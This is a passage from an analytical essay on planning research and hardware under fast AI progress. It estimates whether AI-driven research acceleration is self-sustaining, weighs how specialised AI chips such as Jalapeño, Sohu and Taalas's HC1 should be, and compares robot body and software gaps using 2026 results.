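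Their condition multiplies three effects: how much research raises algorithmic efficiency, how much efficiency raises capability, and how much capability raises research. If the product is above 1, progress accelerates. They set the first at 1, because both efficiency and research effort had been growing about threefold a year. They base the second on the relation between training compute and the index, in which a 2.7-fold increase in compute adds about 6.5 points. One more point therefore takes about 15 percent more efficiency, which takes about 15 percent more research effort. If a point of capability makes research 15 percent more productive, the extra research is just enough to gain the next point.

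The third effect is the hardest to measure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released with Claude Code. If researchers became four times as productive over those 16 points, each point corresponds to a productivity gain of about 9 percent, since 1.09^16 is about 4. At 15 percent per point, they would have become more than nine times as productive.

By this estimate the loop was too weak to sustain itself, but the 9 percent could be too high or too low. It comes from the survey answer that Cunningham and colleagues consider too high, and it measures people's productivity, while the condition depends on the effect on research as a whole. If research as a whole only doubled over the 16 points, each point added 4.4 percent. But the gains have probably grown from one model to the next. If the first eight points had added nothing and the last eight had brought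 the full fourfold gain, each of the last eight would have added 19 percent, which is above the threshold. If the last eight had brought only a doubling, each would have added 9 percent.

The threshold is also uncertain. It drops to 11 percent if the returns to software research are 1.4, as in computer vision, and rises to 19 percent if they are 0.8, as in chess. AI was probably not yet in a self-sustaining acceleration by mid-2026, but 9 percent is too close to a threshold between 11 and 19 percent to justify planning a ten-year programme on the assumption that this will stay true.

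A planner also needs to know how much AI would speed up research. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate that once AI can replace every researcher at an AI company, software progress will at first be 2 to 32 times as fast as it was in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. They hold compute constant and call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

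Suppose this happens in three years, and that a six-year software project moves at today's speed until then. A team that starts now has three years of work left when the change comes and finishes 4.5 months later. A team that waits finishes nine months after the change. The first team's three years of work before the change therefore bring the result forward by only 4.5 months.

If the change doesn't come, however, the team that waited is three years behind. With a 20 percent chance of the change, waiting delays the result by 2.5 years on average, and with a 60 percent chance by 1.4 years. Published forecasts span about the same range. Cunningham and colleagues cite experts and skilled forecasters who in 2025 gave an 8 to 20 percent chance that growth in effective compute (compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would triple by 2029. They also cite Anthropic's Jack Clark, who gave a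 60 percent chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. These forecasts may conflict less than they appear to, because they are about different events. In a passage that Centauri Dreams quotes, Kennedy advised travellers to plan on the known rate of growth and not to delay in the hope of a breakthrough. That advice still seems right for most projects.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work whose results take little time and computing power to check, such as making a model run faster, and less with work that takes a lot to check, such as designing a new kind of model. An agent can try thousands of versions of a piece of code overnight and keep the fastest, but a new model design needs large training runs before anyone knows whether it is better. A laboratory with too few people could therefore leave much of the code tuning to next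 year's agents and put its researchers on model design now. But code that wastes chips costs money every day, so the tuning with the largest savings shouldn't wait.

The gains from easy checking may also run out quickly. If code already runs at half the chip's top speed, no agent can make it more than twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which AI quickly improves one part of the process and overall progress then slows until the other parts catch up.

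### Building for next year's model

Many teams build on models that others train, and have to decide which model to plan for when abilities change quickly. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects well enough for a client to accept. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent completed 2.5 percent of projects when the index came out and 15.8 percent by July 2026. A company that had designed its product around the earlier agents' abilities would have put a lot of effort into problems that the next models partly solved. A company that had expected agents to do most projects unaided would also have been wrong, since the best agent still failed at 84 percent.

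The choice depends mainly on how long a project will take. Suppose a model due in a year will fix a weakness in the present one. A workaround that takes two months to build will be useful for ten months, while one that takes nine months will be useful for only three. Short projects should therefore fit the present model, and projects that will take close to a year should fit the next one. A design that works only with the next model can't be used if that model is late or lacks the expected ability, so it is safer if the design also works with the present model, even badly.

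The easiest way for the team to check a forecast of the next model's abilities is to apply the same method to data from a year or two ago and compare the prediction with what happened. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* made a similar comparison for the length of tasks that models can complete. Several models reached the predicted length one to three months early, which is a tolerable error for a one-year plan.

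Larger errors happen when the trend changes. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best ECI score has grown 90 percent faster since April 2024, around the time reasoning models began to appear. Someone who extended the old trend from that month would have predicted only about half of the next two years' progress. It helps to prepare two more versions of the plan, one for progress at twice the expected rate and one for progress at half the expected rate, and see which decisions stay the same.

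An overall score can also hide differences in the ability a team needs. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166 points to Claude Fable 5.1's 164, but Fable 5.1 led on software engineering by 167 to 164. The two models' successors also had nearly the same overall score, but they were 17 points apart on Epoch AI's real work. A team that needs an agent to write code or plan experiments should forecast that skill separately, then collect 20 or 30 of its own tasks and test each new model on them as it comes out. The team can leave the decisions that depend most on the forecast until the last date that won't delay the project.

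## Choosing how closely a chip should fit today's models

A chip designer has to guess what models will look like two or three years ahead and can't change the silicon afterwards, whereas a software team that guesses wrong about next year's model can rewrite its product in weeks. A general chip will run most of what researchers think of in the meantime, but a specialised one is useful only as long as people still want the models it fits.

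### Five designs, from general to specialised

| Design | Fixed in the silicon | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Graphics processor | Thousands of arithmetic units, some of them only for multiplying matrices (grids of numbers) | Almost nothing that AI researchers use |
| Google's TPU | A large grid of multipliers | Speed on matrices that fit the grid badly |
| OpenAI's Jalapeño | A balance of arithmetic, memory and networking chosen for inference | Training new models |
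| Etched's Sohu, as announced in 2024 | The operations of a Transformer | Training, and every other kind of network |
| Taalas's HC1 | The design and parameters of one model | Every other model |

A graphics processor does the same simple calculation on thousands of numbers at once, which suits both images and neural networks. It can run training methods that nobody has invented yet. But data reaches the arithmetic units through a complicated memory system, and Shan and colleagues explain that programmers have to hide the delays by giving the chip a lot of work at a time. Graphics processors have also become less general. Nvidia's recent ones have special support for Transformers, and *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026), a paper on hardware for AI agents, cites Nvidia's Rubin CPX as an early sign of further specialisation.

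In a TPU, numbers pass from one multiplier to the next across a grid, so the chip fetches each number once and uses it many times. The drawback is that the chip wastes capacity when a matrix doesn't fit the grid. If the grid is 256 columns wide, a matrix with 300 columns takes two passes, the same as a matrix with 512, and the chip wastes 41 percent of its capacity. A grid 64 columns wide would need five passes but waste only 6 percent. Shan and colleagues say that TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Etched's chips have very large grids, and can need large batches of requests or matrices whose dimensions divide evenly by the grid's to run efficiently.

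The TPU nevertheless shows how a specialised chip can outlast the models it was meant for. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi et al., 2017) reported that simple layered networks made up 61 percent of the work on Google's first TPU and LSTMs 29 percent. The Transformer appeared that same year and replaced most of them, yet later TPUs trained and ran Transformers well. Google had built matrix multiplication, which Transformers also use, into the silicon and left the order of operations to software.

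OpenAI made a similar choice with Jalapeño. The chip has smaller grids than a TPU, and each group of processing cores has its own slice of memory nearby, so data travels a shorter distance. Shan and colleagues found that the chip runs many models from other developers, and they say press coverage was wrong to describe it as a chip for OpenAI's own models. OpenAI's engineers also got the computer game Doom running on it.

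In OpenAI's own measurements, Jalapeño finished requests 1.7 to 3.6 times faster than the comparison systems and did more work per watt. Those systems used Nvidia's Blackwell chips, although Nvidia was starting to ship the next generation, Rubin. OpenAI also calculated work per watt from each chip's rated power, not the power it drew in the test. Shan and colleagues watched the runs in OpenAI's laboratory, but the numbers came from OpenAI, and the tests didn't include long agent tasks or the newest open models. Compared with early Rubin results, Jalapeño still did more work per megawatt, but each token cost about the same. Nvidia's system achieved its results by predicting several tokens ahead, which Jalapeño did not yet do, so Jalapeño's cost could still fall a good deal.

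Etched went further and designed a chip, Sohu, to run only Transformers. Leaving out the circuits that let other chips run other programs makes more room for arithmetic. In its 2024 launch announcement, Etched claimed that eight Sohu chips would replace 160 of Nvidia's H100s, a 20-fold gain per chip. Its benchmark had 2,048 tokens of input for every 128 of output. That ratio favours a chip that is strong in arithmetic, because reading a prompt depends more on arithmetic than on memory. Sohu could not run the older networks that recognise images, the systems that choose advertisements on social media, or the protein-folding program AlphaFold 2.

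Etched had its first working chips about two years later. Converge Digest reported in June 2026 that customers were testing Etched's systems with several Transformers and with Mamba, which keeps a running summary of the text as an LSTM does. If the report is right, the chip Etched built is more flexible than the one it announced, which suggests that the company or its customers no longer wanted to depend entirely on Transformers.

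Taalas, a startup in Toronto, builds a model's parameters into its chip's circuits, so the chip doesn't have to fetch them from memory for every token. Its chief executive, Bajic, says in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that the chip, called the HC1, runs Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024, at 17,000 tokens a second for each user. By Taalas's own figures, that is nearly ten times as fast as the best alternative, and the chip uses a tenth of the power and costs a twentieth as much to build. It needs no stacked memory or liquid cooling. Users can change how much text the model considers and add small sets of parameters to adjust its behaviour. Bajic admits that the model answers somewhat worse than it does on a graphics processor, because Taalas stored most of its parameters with only three bits each. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* describes the HC1 as a technology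 demonstrator.

Size is a bigger problem than those missing bits. The HC1 holds 8 billion parameters, so a model with a trillion would need about 125 chips. Each would hold different parameters, so the factory would have to make about 125 versions. Taalas says its second generation will be considerably denser, and it planned to put a leading model on it by winter.

In August 2026, AMD announced an agreement to buy Taalas, subject to regulators' approval (AMD, 2026). AMD hasn't disclosed the price, according to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026), so it's hard to tell how much demand for one-model chips the deal reflects. AMD plans to combine Taalas's technology with its own graphics processors. In the announcement, AMD praises the engineers as much as the chip and doesn't promise to sell chips with a single model built in.

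### How long a tenfold lead lasts

Suppose a designer starts work on a chip that will be ten times as good as today's rivals, measured by the work it does per dollar. If rival chips improve by a factor of r each year, the lead is gone after

ln 10 / ln r years.

If the new chip can run new models, it benefits from better software as much as its rivals do. They catch up only through better chips, which improve by a factor of about 1.3 a year, so the lead lasts 8.8 years. If the chip can't run new models, its rivals also gain from software that improves threefold a year, so r is 1.3 × 3 = 3.9 and the lead lasts 1.7 years.

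Both periods start when the designer fixes the design, so they include manufacturing time. If manufacturing takes two years, the flexible chip is 5.9 times as good as its rivals when it arrives, while the inflexible one is already a third worse than they are.

Most designs fall between these extremes, because they can use some software improvements but not others. If software efficiency doubles four times and a chip can use three of those doublings, it gets 75 percent of the gains:

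| Share of software gains the chip can use | How long a tenfold lead lasts |
|---|---|
| 100% | 8.8 years |
| 90% | 6.2 years |
| 75% | 4.3 years |
| 50% | 2.8 years |
| None | 1.7 years |

If a chip misses a tenth of the software gains, its lead ends more than two and a half years sooner. To make up for that over a five-year life, including design time, the chip would have to start out 1.7 times as good. A designer should therefore be reluctant to give up the last bit of flexibility for a small gain in speed.

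The threefold rate matters even to customers who are satisfied with an old model, because it measures how fast the cost of equally good answers falls. Someone content with Llama 3.1 8B could keep using the chip, but could also switch to a newer, smaller model that does the same job on an ordinary chip.

When Taalas unveiled the HC1 in early 2026, its model, Llama 3.1, was about a year and a half old. If the computing needed for a given quality falls threefold a year, the best new model of the same quality would have needed only about a fifth as much. Taalas compared chips running the same model, so its tenfold lead in power use might shrink to about twofold against an ordinary chip running an up-to-date one. This is a rough estimate, because the threefold rate is an average over very different models and may not hold for small ones.

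Taalas's answer is to make new chips quickly. Bajic says the company can turn a model it has never seen into silicon in two months. A chip with a tenfold lead when work on it begins would then be 8 times as good as its rivals when it arrives, and still twice as good after a year of service. The owner could replace it every year, since five HC1-type chips, each a twentieth of the price of an ordinary chip, would cost a quarter as much as one ordinary chip that lasts five years. This works only if the price and the two-month turnaround also hold for large models, which Taalas had not shown when it made the claim.

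For some customers, speed matters more than cost. A person talking to a computer notices a delay of half a second, and when an agent takes a thousand steps in a row, the delays add up. If a specialised chip responds faster than any ordinary chip can, these customers may keep paying for it even after it stops being cheaper.

The cost of designing the chip matters less than it used to, at least for a large company. A team of 24 at Taalas spent $30 million on the company's first product. If a chip cuts the cost of some work by 90 percent, its owner recovers $30 million by moving $33 million of spending to it. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about 80 times that $33 million on running models in 2025. A chip made with the newest manufacturing methods would cost far more to design, but a company of Anthropic's size could still afford it. The bigger risk is that the company's customers will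 move to another model before it has enough chips.

### The pace of general chips

The 8.8 years depend on rivals improving by only 1.3 times a year, a rate for arithmetic per dollar. They may be improving faster at inference. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li describes an index that counts memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic. Using that index, Li found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold a year. Raw compute grew only 2.6-fold a year, so the average chip in use became about 1.8 times better at agent work each year, relative to its arithmetic speed.

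If we multiply that by the 1.3-fold gain in arithmetic per dollar, rivals improve about 2.3-fold a year. A tenfold lead then lasts 2.8 years for a chip that can run new models and 1.2 years for one that can't. One year of data is too little to rely on, and Epoch AI expects the growth to slow. Newer chips may also cost more relative to their arithmetic. Still, anyone planning an inference chip should calculate with both rates, because the lower rate alone could make a weak project look safe.

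Nvidia's own figures support the same conclusion. The company says that better chips and software together let its GB300 systems do up to 50 times as much work per megawatt as its older Hopper systems. The H100, the baseline for Etched's 20-fold claim in 2024, is a Hopper chip. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Nvidia's is a best case per megawatt and Etched's is per chip. Even so, Etched's claim had lost much of its force before its systems reached customers.

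Jalapeño's lead is smaller. It does 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as Blackwell, and at an improvement rate of 1.3 times a year, that advantage would last from about 18 months to two and a half years. Shan and colleagues report that production will increase gradually during 2027, with most of the chips due at the end of that year, so an 18-month lead would have only a few months left by then. An improved version, already in the factory in August, does about 25 percent more work per watt, which adds about ten months. OpenAI also pays Broadcom's profit margin instead of Nvidia's larger one, and that saving doesn't shrink over time.

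### When the workload changes

A chip can become unsuitable even if models barely change, because people can start using the models differently. According to NVIDIA, programming questions rose from 11 percent to about half of AI queries in one year. Coding agents keep long histories, and SemiAnalysis explains that these strain a chip's memory so much that the system has to move some of the data to slower storage. Testing a chip with short, separate questions would not reveal this problem.

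*Heterogeneous Computing* argues that agent tasks vary so much in the arithmetic and memory they need that data centres should mix different kinds of hardware. For example, one chip could read prompts and another could write answers. OpenAI decided against this for Jalapeño and uses the same chip for both, because the balance between reading and writing keeps changing.

Suppose a company can buy either 100 general chips, each of which does one unit of reading or writing an hour, or 50 reading chips and 50 writing chips, each 1.5 times as fast at its own job. When the work is half reading and half writing, the specialised chips do 150 units an hour and the general ones do 100. If reading grows to 80 percent of the work, the specialised chips do only about 94 units an hour, fewer than the general ones, because the reading chips can do no more than 75 units of reading and the writing chips are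 idle most of the time. The two sets of chips do the same amount of work when reading is 75 percent of the total.

Mixed hardware suits a company that can predict its workload or add new chips often enough to correct the balance. A cloud company with thousands of customers may be able to predict its workload, because changes in one customer's work partly cancel out changes in another's. A company with one main product is less protected from changes in demand.

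### How AI shortens chip design

The faster a chip is developed, the more closely it can fit today's models. Each month saved makes a chip that can't adapt to new models 12 percent better relative to its rivals when it arrives, compared with only about 2 percent for a flexible chip. If AI shortens chip development without speeding up progress in models, specialised chips gain far more than general ones.

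OpenAI says its models helped take Jalapeño from initial design to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory, in nine months. The Tom's Hardware article *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* gives 18 to 24 months as typical. It isn't clear how much of the difference comes from AI. Tom's Hardware notes that Broadcom reuses many of its existing circuits in new chips, which also saves time. Shan and colleagues count from the first hiring and get about 16 months, much closer to normal.

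OpenAI says AI helped engineers try out different versions of a circuit, measure them and check them for errors. According to Shan and colleagues, OpenAI claims that AI also shrank one type of arithmetic unit by 8 percent and the matrix-multiplying part by 10 percent, which makes room for more of both. OpenAI hasn't published a comparison with engineers working without AI, so outsiders can't tell how long those engineers would have taken to find the same savings.

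An older example is AlphaChip, Google's program for placing the large blocks of a chip so that the wires between them stay short. In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021) trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for layouts with short and uncrowded wires. In under six hours it produced layouts that matched or beat those of human experts, and Google has used it for several generations of TPU.

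Other researchers dispute how much better AlphaChip is. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the method for *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* and found that older techniques often did as well or better. Google's team replied that the test had left out the program's training on earlier chips and used far less computing power. Google's continued use of AlphaChip is some evidence that it is useful, but a company can keep a tool that is only slightly better than the alternatives. Either way, placing the blocks is only one step in designing a chip.

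Jalapeño's timetable shows how much of the work comes before and after the design:

| Step | When |
|---|---|
| Hiring and planning | Mid-2024 to early 2025 |
| Design, up to tape-out | Nine months, to November 2025 |
| Making the first chips | About six months |
| Testing the first chips, making a second version | From about May 2026 |
| First use in data centres (planned) | End of 2026 |
| Most of the planned chips | End of 2027 |

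Design took nine months of the three and a half years from the first hiring to large-scale production. If AI had designed the chip in a day, the project would still have taken about two years and nine months. A mistake found only in the finished chips means waiting months for another batch. Data centres also need power and cooling before they can use the chips. Shan and colleagues say that connecting a site to the electricity grid often takes longer than building it.

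AI may help more after the chip exists. Programmers normally need years to make a new kind of chip run many models well, which has protected Nvidia from competitors because most AI software supports its chips. OpenAI used its Codex coding tool to get three open models running fast on Jalapeño within two months, though none of them were in the original production plan. It had also designed the chip so that programs behave predictably, which makes it easier for AI to improve them by trial and error.

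If AI can write the low-level programs for each new model, one of the best arguments for general chips is weaker, because an unusual chip can keep up as long as its circuits can do the necessary operations at a reasonable speed. This helps Jalapeño and perhaps Etched, but not the HC1, whose parameters can't be replaced by a program. OpenAI's engineers also know their chip unusually well, so a customer who buys a chip from a startup may find the programming harder.

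### Lisp machines and the Fifth Generation

In the 1970s and 1980s, much AI research used the programming language Lisp, which ordinary computers ran slowly. Researchers at MIT built computers especially for it, and companies such as Symbolics sold them. In these Lisp machines, every piece of data carried a label for its type, and the hardware could check the label while doing the arithmetic. Programmers loved the machines, but cheaper workstations from companies like Sun soon ran Lisp fast enough, and the market for Lisp machines collapsed around 1987. Symbolics went bankrupt in 1993.

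Japan's government made a larger bet in 1982, when it started the Fifth Generation project. Over ten years it spent about $400 million on computers with many processors for logic programming, in which the programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer searches for what follows from them. Its computers worked, but ordinary ones had caught up by the time the project ended, and few people outside it wanted to use logic programming.

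Hennessy and Patterson's textbook *Computer Architecture* puts the growth in processor speed at about 25 percent a year until 1986 and 52 percent a year after that. General processors therefore became about 30 times as fast during the project. A special computer designed at the start would have had to be 30 times as fast as the general processors of that time to match those available at the end. The makers of general processors could also spend more on research because they sold to a broad market, while Symbolics had only a few thousand customers to pay for its next design.

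Those conditions have partly changed. General chips' arithmetic per dollar now improves by a factor of about 1.3 a year, so a good specialised design should keep its lead for longer. The AI market is also big enough to support several kinds of chip. Today's designers should worry more about the other reason the Fifth Generation failed, which is that the kind of software it was built for went out of fashion.

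### The hardware lottery

Chips also influence which software people invent. Sara Hooker's *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) argues that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if another idea is better. Her main example is neural networks, whose algorithms existed for decades before chips could run them fast enough. In 2012, a team at Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, Coates and colleagues trained a network of about the same size on three machines with graphics chips.

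Engineers designed graphics chips for video games, not neural networks. If games had needed a different kind of arithmetic, deep learning might have arrived years later, and researchers might have turned to another approach instead.

Hooker expects the problem to get worse as chips become more specialised, because ideas that don't suit them will be at a greater disadvantage. Suppose a new kind of model needs half as many operations as a Transformer, but the chip performs those operations at a fifth of its usual speed. The new model takes two and a half times as long in a test, so the laboratory drops it and may never learn that it would have been twice as fast on a suitable chip.

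Etched used its 2024 announcement to pitch its Sohu chip partly on the grounds that any replacement for the Transformer would have to run faster on graphics processors than Transformers run on Sohu. If Sohu runs Transformers 20 times as fast as graphics processors do, a new architecture would have to be more than 20 times as fast as the Transformer on graphics processors. This might make the investment safer for Etched's customers, but it would be bad for the field, since most improvements are much smaller than that and build on one another.

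A laboratory can protect its research fairly cheaply by serving customers from specialised chips and running its experiments on general ones, roughly as OpenAI does. It can also record how many operations each new idea needs, how much memory traffic it creates, and how long it takes to run. If an idea needs few operations but runs slowly, engineers can check whether better code or a different chip would fix it. Most researchers look only at the time, because they have to wait for the result.

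### Signs that a design fits too closely or too loosely

The most useful test of a planned chip is how it would run models that its designers hadn't seen. A company can take a design from two years ago and simulate how it runs models released since. OpenAI says its simulator predicts Jalapeño's speed to within 5 percent, so this test can be done before a chip is manufactured. If a new model runs at less than half the speed expected from its operations and memory traffic, the designers have probably fixed something in hardware that they should have left to software.

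A business case that works only for one number format, one matrix size or one ratio of reading to writing is also a bad sign. The designers can change each of these by a factor of two and recalculate the savings. They should do the same for the delivery date, since a chip that pays for itself only if it arrives on time has almost no margin when rivals improve by 2.3 times a year. Customers who ask for a guarantee that the chip will run next year's models have probably made the same calculation.

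A design can be too general as well. Engineers can measure how much of a chip's area and energy goes to functions that its main programs never use. A company that fills a data centre with training chips and then uses them only to serve customers is paying for circuits it doesn't need. If the arithmetic units spend most of their time waiting for memory, as they can when a chip answers one user at a time, a chip with fewer arithmetic units and faster memory would do the same work for less money. It is also fairly safe to build an operation into silicon if programs have relied on it through several generations of models, as they have on matrix multiplication.

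An engineer with an offer from a chip company can learn a lot by asking to see how fast the chip runs a model released after its design was finished. Jalapeño's designers have an answer because they tested the chip on models they hadn't planned for. If the company has no such result, the engineer should ask how soon it can make the next chip. Two months would be a good answer if the company has already made a chip that quickly for a model people want to use.

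## Judging whether a robot is held back by its body or its software

Like a chip designer, a robot company has to commit to hardware before anyone has built the models that will run on it. But the robot company has a harder time finding out what to improve. Engineers can measure whether arithmetic or memory is slowing a chip down. A robot may drop a cup because its fingers are too weak, its sensors didn't detect the cup slipping, or its software chose a bad grip.

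An AI system's embodiment is the body, sensors and motors through which it acts. A robot's hand may be a gripper with two parallel fingers or a copy of a human hand, such as the SharpaWave, which has five fingers and 22 joints. Cameras capture the robot's surroundings, sensors measure its joint angles, and some robots also have fingertip sensors that measure pressure.

A control model turns these readings into movement. Many robots now use a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and produces motor commands. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes one network that reads the head cameras, palm cameras and fingertip sensors of its humanoid robot and controls every joint from the legs to the fingers. A lower-level network, trained in more than 200,000 simulated environments at once, carries out the movements. Most control models also need recordings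 of the task, which people usually make by steering a robot remotely (teleoperation).

### Where robots get their training data

A language model learns to produce text, and the internet already holds trillions of examples that people wrote for other reasons. A robot has to produce motor commands, and people leave no record of those when they wash a plate. A video shows where their hands went, but not how hard they gripped or what a robot's motors would have to do.

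In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, the roboticist Ken Goldberg (2025) puts the gap in training data between robots and models that learn from internet text and images at 100,000 years. According to NYU's summary of a talk by Goldberg, the figure comes from converting those models' training data into time. Reading 10 trillion tokens at 240 words a minute without sleeping would take a person about 60,000 years, which is roughly the same size. Maxam (2026), in *Xiaomi's humanoid robots complete a full 8-hour shift at its EV factory*, reports that Xiaomi trained the model for its factory robots on 100,000 hours of robot data. That is about 11 years, or a nine-thousandth of Goldberg's figure.

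Goldberg proposes using conventional engineering to make robots good enough to sell, then collecting data while they work. Data collection could be quick if enough people bought the robots. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes a Chinese government programme that aims to be able to deploy robots by the ten thousand by the end of 2026. If 10,000 robots each worked eight hours a day, they would record 100,000 years of experience in about 30 years; 100,000 robots would take about three.

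The robot maker Figure prefers to use recordings of people, and its *Index* dataset consists of videos that people upload of themselves at work. Figure's *Introducing Index* reports that the dataset grows by 4.9 years of human work every day. At that rate, collecting 100,000 years of data would take 56 years. Figure is aiming for a rate 100 times as high, which would cut the time to about seven months.

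This answers Goldberg only if a robot can learn about as well from an hour of human work as from an hour of its own. *TouchBridge* (2026) tested something close to this by training one model on 60 recordings of human hands and another on 60 recordings of a steered robot. The model trained on human hands succeeded in 72.5 percent of trials and the other in 77.5 percent, but people recorded the human demonstrations seven times as fast. A team with a fixed number of working hours would probably do better with the human recordings. However, the recordings in *TouchBridge* showed the same tasks that the robot then had to do, whereas most of *Index* shows people doing something else.

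Figure tested *Index* in September 2026 with its Helix 2.5 model. The company rented 30 homes around San Francisco and had its robots tidy living rooms, make beds and fold towels. The robots had practised these tasks elsewhere but had never seen the homes or the objects. 华尔街见闻's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* reports that a trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task, which for the living room meant putting away all 13 to 15 toys, without any safety intervention. The robots succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56 percent, according to 凤凰网's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). A model with the same design and practice data, but no training on *Index*, succeeded in 9 percent.

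The robots had the same bodies in both cases, so the whole 47-point improvement came from data. The company was testing its own product, but the comparison is fair and the difference is far too large to be luck. Goldberg is right that robots have much less data than language models. But nobody knows whether they need 100,000 years of it, and human recordings seem to be a good substitute for at least some of it.

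### By hand, by remote control and alone

The Figure test doesn't show why the robots still failed 44 percent of the time. To find out, Figure could have had skilled people steer the same robots through the same tasks. If the people had failed just as often, better software might not have helped much.

The full test compares success rates when a person does a task by hand, when the same person steers the robot, and when the robot works alone. Steering keeps the person's judgement but replaces their body, so the drop in success from working by hand to steering is the body gap. When the robot works alone, it has the same body but lacks the person's judgement, so the further drop is the software gap. If the success rates are 100, 80 and 50 percent, the body gap is 20 points and the software gap is 30.

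Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-level Dexterous Teleoperation*, provide most of the numbers for a real example. They mounted a SharpaWave hand on a robot arm and had people steer it through seven difficult tasks, 15 times each. They then used 50 recordings per task to train a model to do shorter versions of three of them alone:

| Task | Steered | Alone | Software gap |
|---|---|---|---|
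| Light bulb | 13 of 15 | 7 of 15 | 40 points |
| Hammer | 10 of 15 | 11 of 15 | −7 points |
| Brush | 11 of 15 | 6 of 15 | 33 points |
| All three | 76% | 53% | 22 points |

Assuming that a person would succeed every time by hand, the body gap is 24 points, about the same as the software gap. But the robot working alone had an easier job because it didn't have to put the objects back. In the light bulb task, people steering the hand screwed the bulb in and out in all 15 trials, and their only two failures came when putting it down. For the part of that task that the robot also did alone, the body gap is therefore zero and the software gap is 53 points.

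Even the 24 points overstate how much the body is at fault. Li and colleagues first had people steer the robot hand by a standard method, in which its fingers copy the operator's, and people succeeded in only 5.7 percent of trials across the seven tasks. The team then trained a controller in simulation to work out which finger movements would bring the object to the position the operator wanted. With this controller and the same hand, people succeeded in 75.2 percent of trials. Good results under steering therefore show that the body is good enough, but poor results may come from the controls.

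People don't always control a robot as well as it could be controlled, either. *SLIM* (2025) found that a trained model operated a four-legged robot with an arm faster and more accurately than people did. The people had trouble judging distance through a single camera and got tired. The software may therefore still have room to improve even when the software gap is zero or less, as with the hammer.

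A robot can also have a high success rate and still have a slow body. In *Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance* (2026), people picked up a pen in all 40 attempts both by hand and when steering a robot with the best method, but they took 7 seconds by hand and 31 seconds with the robot. The delay varies a lot between robots and tasks. In *Towards Human-level Intelligence via Human-like Whole-Body Manipulation* (2025), an expert steering a different robot took only 28 percent longer than by hand on a simple task and 41 percent longer on a complex one. A factory should measure both success and time, since a robot that never fails can still slow production.

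The test takes little extra effort for a company that already steers its robots to collect data, but it requires more trials than most researchers run. A company would need about 85 trials of each kind to reliably tell a 75 percent success rate from a 55 percent one. With only 15 of each, a 20-point gap could easily be due to chance.

### Robot results from 2026

Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2 in July. It controls several kinds of robot, including the whole body of Apptronik's humanoid Apollo 2 (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). The table's success rates for Gemini Robotics 2 come from humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, and those for the factory robots come from Xinhua and from TechNode's *Xiaomi updates progress on humanoid robots in auto factory* (2026). The companies ran all these tests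 themselves.

| Robot or model | Task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| PIABOT G2 | One station in an electronics factory | 2,283 of 2,283 |
| Xiaomi humanoid | Some tasks in a car factory | 98% |
| Aitu humanoid | Separating one type of fabric | 97% |
| Gemini Robotics 2, two-finger gripper | Picking up, sorting and inserting objects | 74–90% |
| Gemini Robotics 2, whole body | Picking things up from a table, shelf or floor | 46–76% |
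| Gemini Robotics 2, SharpaWave hand | Bulbs, bags and a dustpan | 32–92% |
| Figure Helix 2.5 | Housework in unfamiliar homes | 237 of 420 |

Robots do best at a fixed workstation, where the objects and their positions hardly change. That is partly because factories choose jobs that suit the robot's body. But Figure's humanoid robots have also done factory work, so their poorer results in homes are probably due in large part to software that can't yet handle unfamiliar surroundings.

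Small differences in success rate matter a lot in a factory when the rate is near 100 percent. Salvador (2026) reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that an earlier Figure robot moved more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours at a BMW plant, or one part every 50 seconds. At that pace, a robot with the 90.2 percent success rate Xiaomi had in March would need help about every eight and a half minutes. At the 98 percent Xiaomi reached in July, it would need help every 42 minutes, so one person could look after several robots.

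The three-way test also applies to screwing in a light bulb. Gemini Robotics 2 succeeded in 36 percent of trials with the SharpaWave hand, while Li and colleagues' operators succeeded every time with the same kind of hand. The arms and test conditions were different, and Li and colleagues used a motion-capture system to track the bulb's exact position. Even so, if a person can do the job with that hand, most of Gemini Robotics 2's failures probably come from the software or the cameras, and a better hand would be a poor use of Google DeepMind's money.

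Folding T-shirts gives the opposite result. The startup Physical Intelligence had its π0.7 model fold them on the UR5e, an industrial arm for which it had no laundry recordings. According to ForkLog, the model did about as well as operators with hundreds of hours of experience steering robots. tokenfeed reports that the model succeeded 80 percent of the time and that the operators were new to that arm. The software gap was therefore close to zero, though the operators would probably have improved with practice.

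Tesla has been more cautious in describing its results than its plans. In January, Elon Musk told investors that the company's Optimus robots were not yet doing much useful work in its factories.

### Whether dexterity depends on touch

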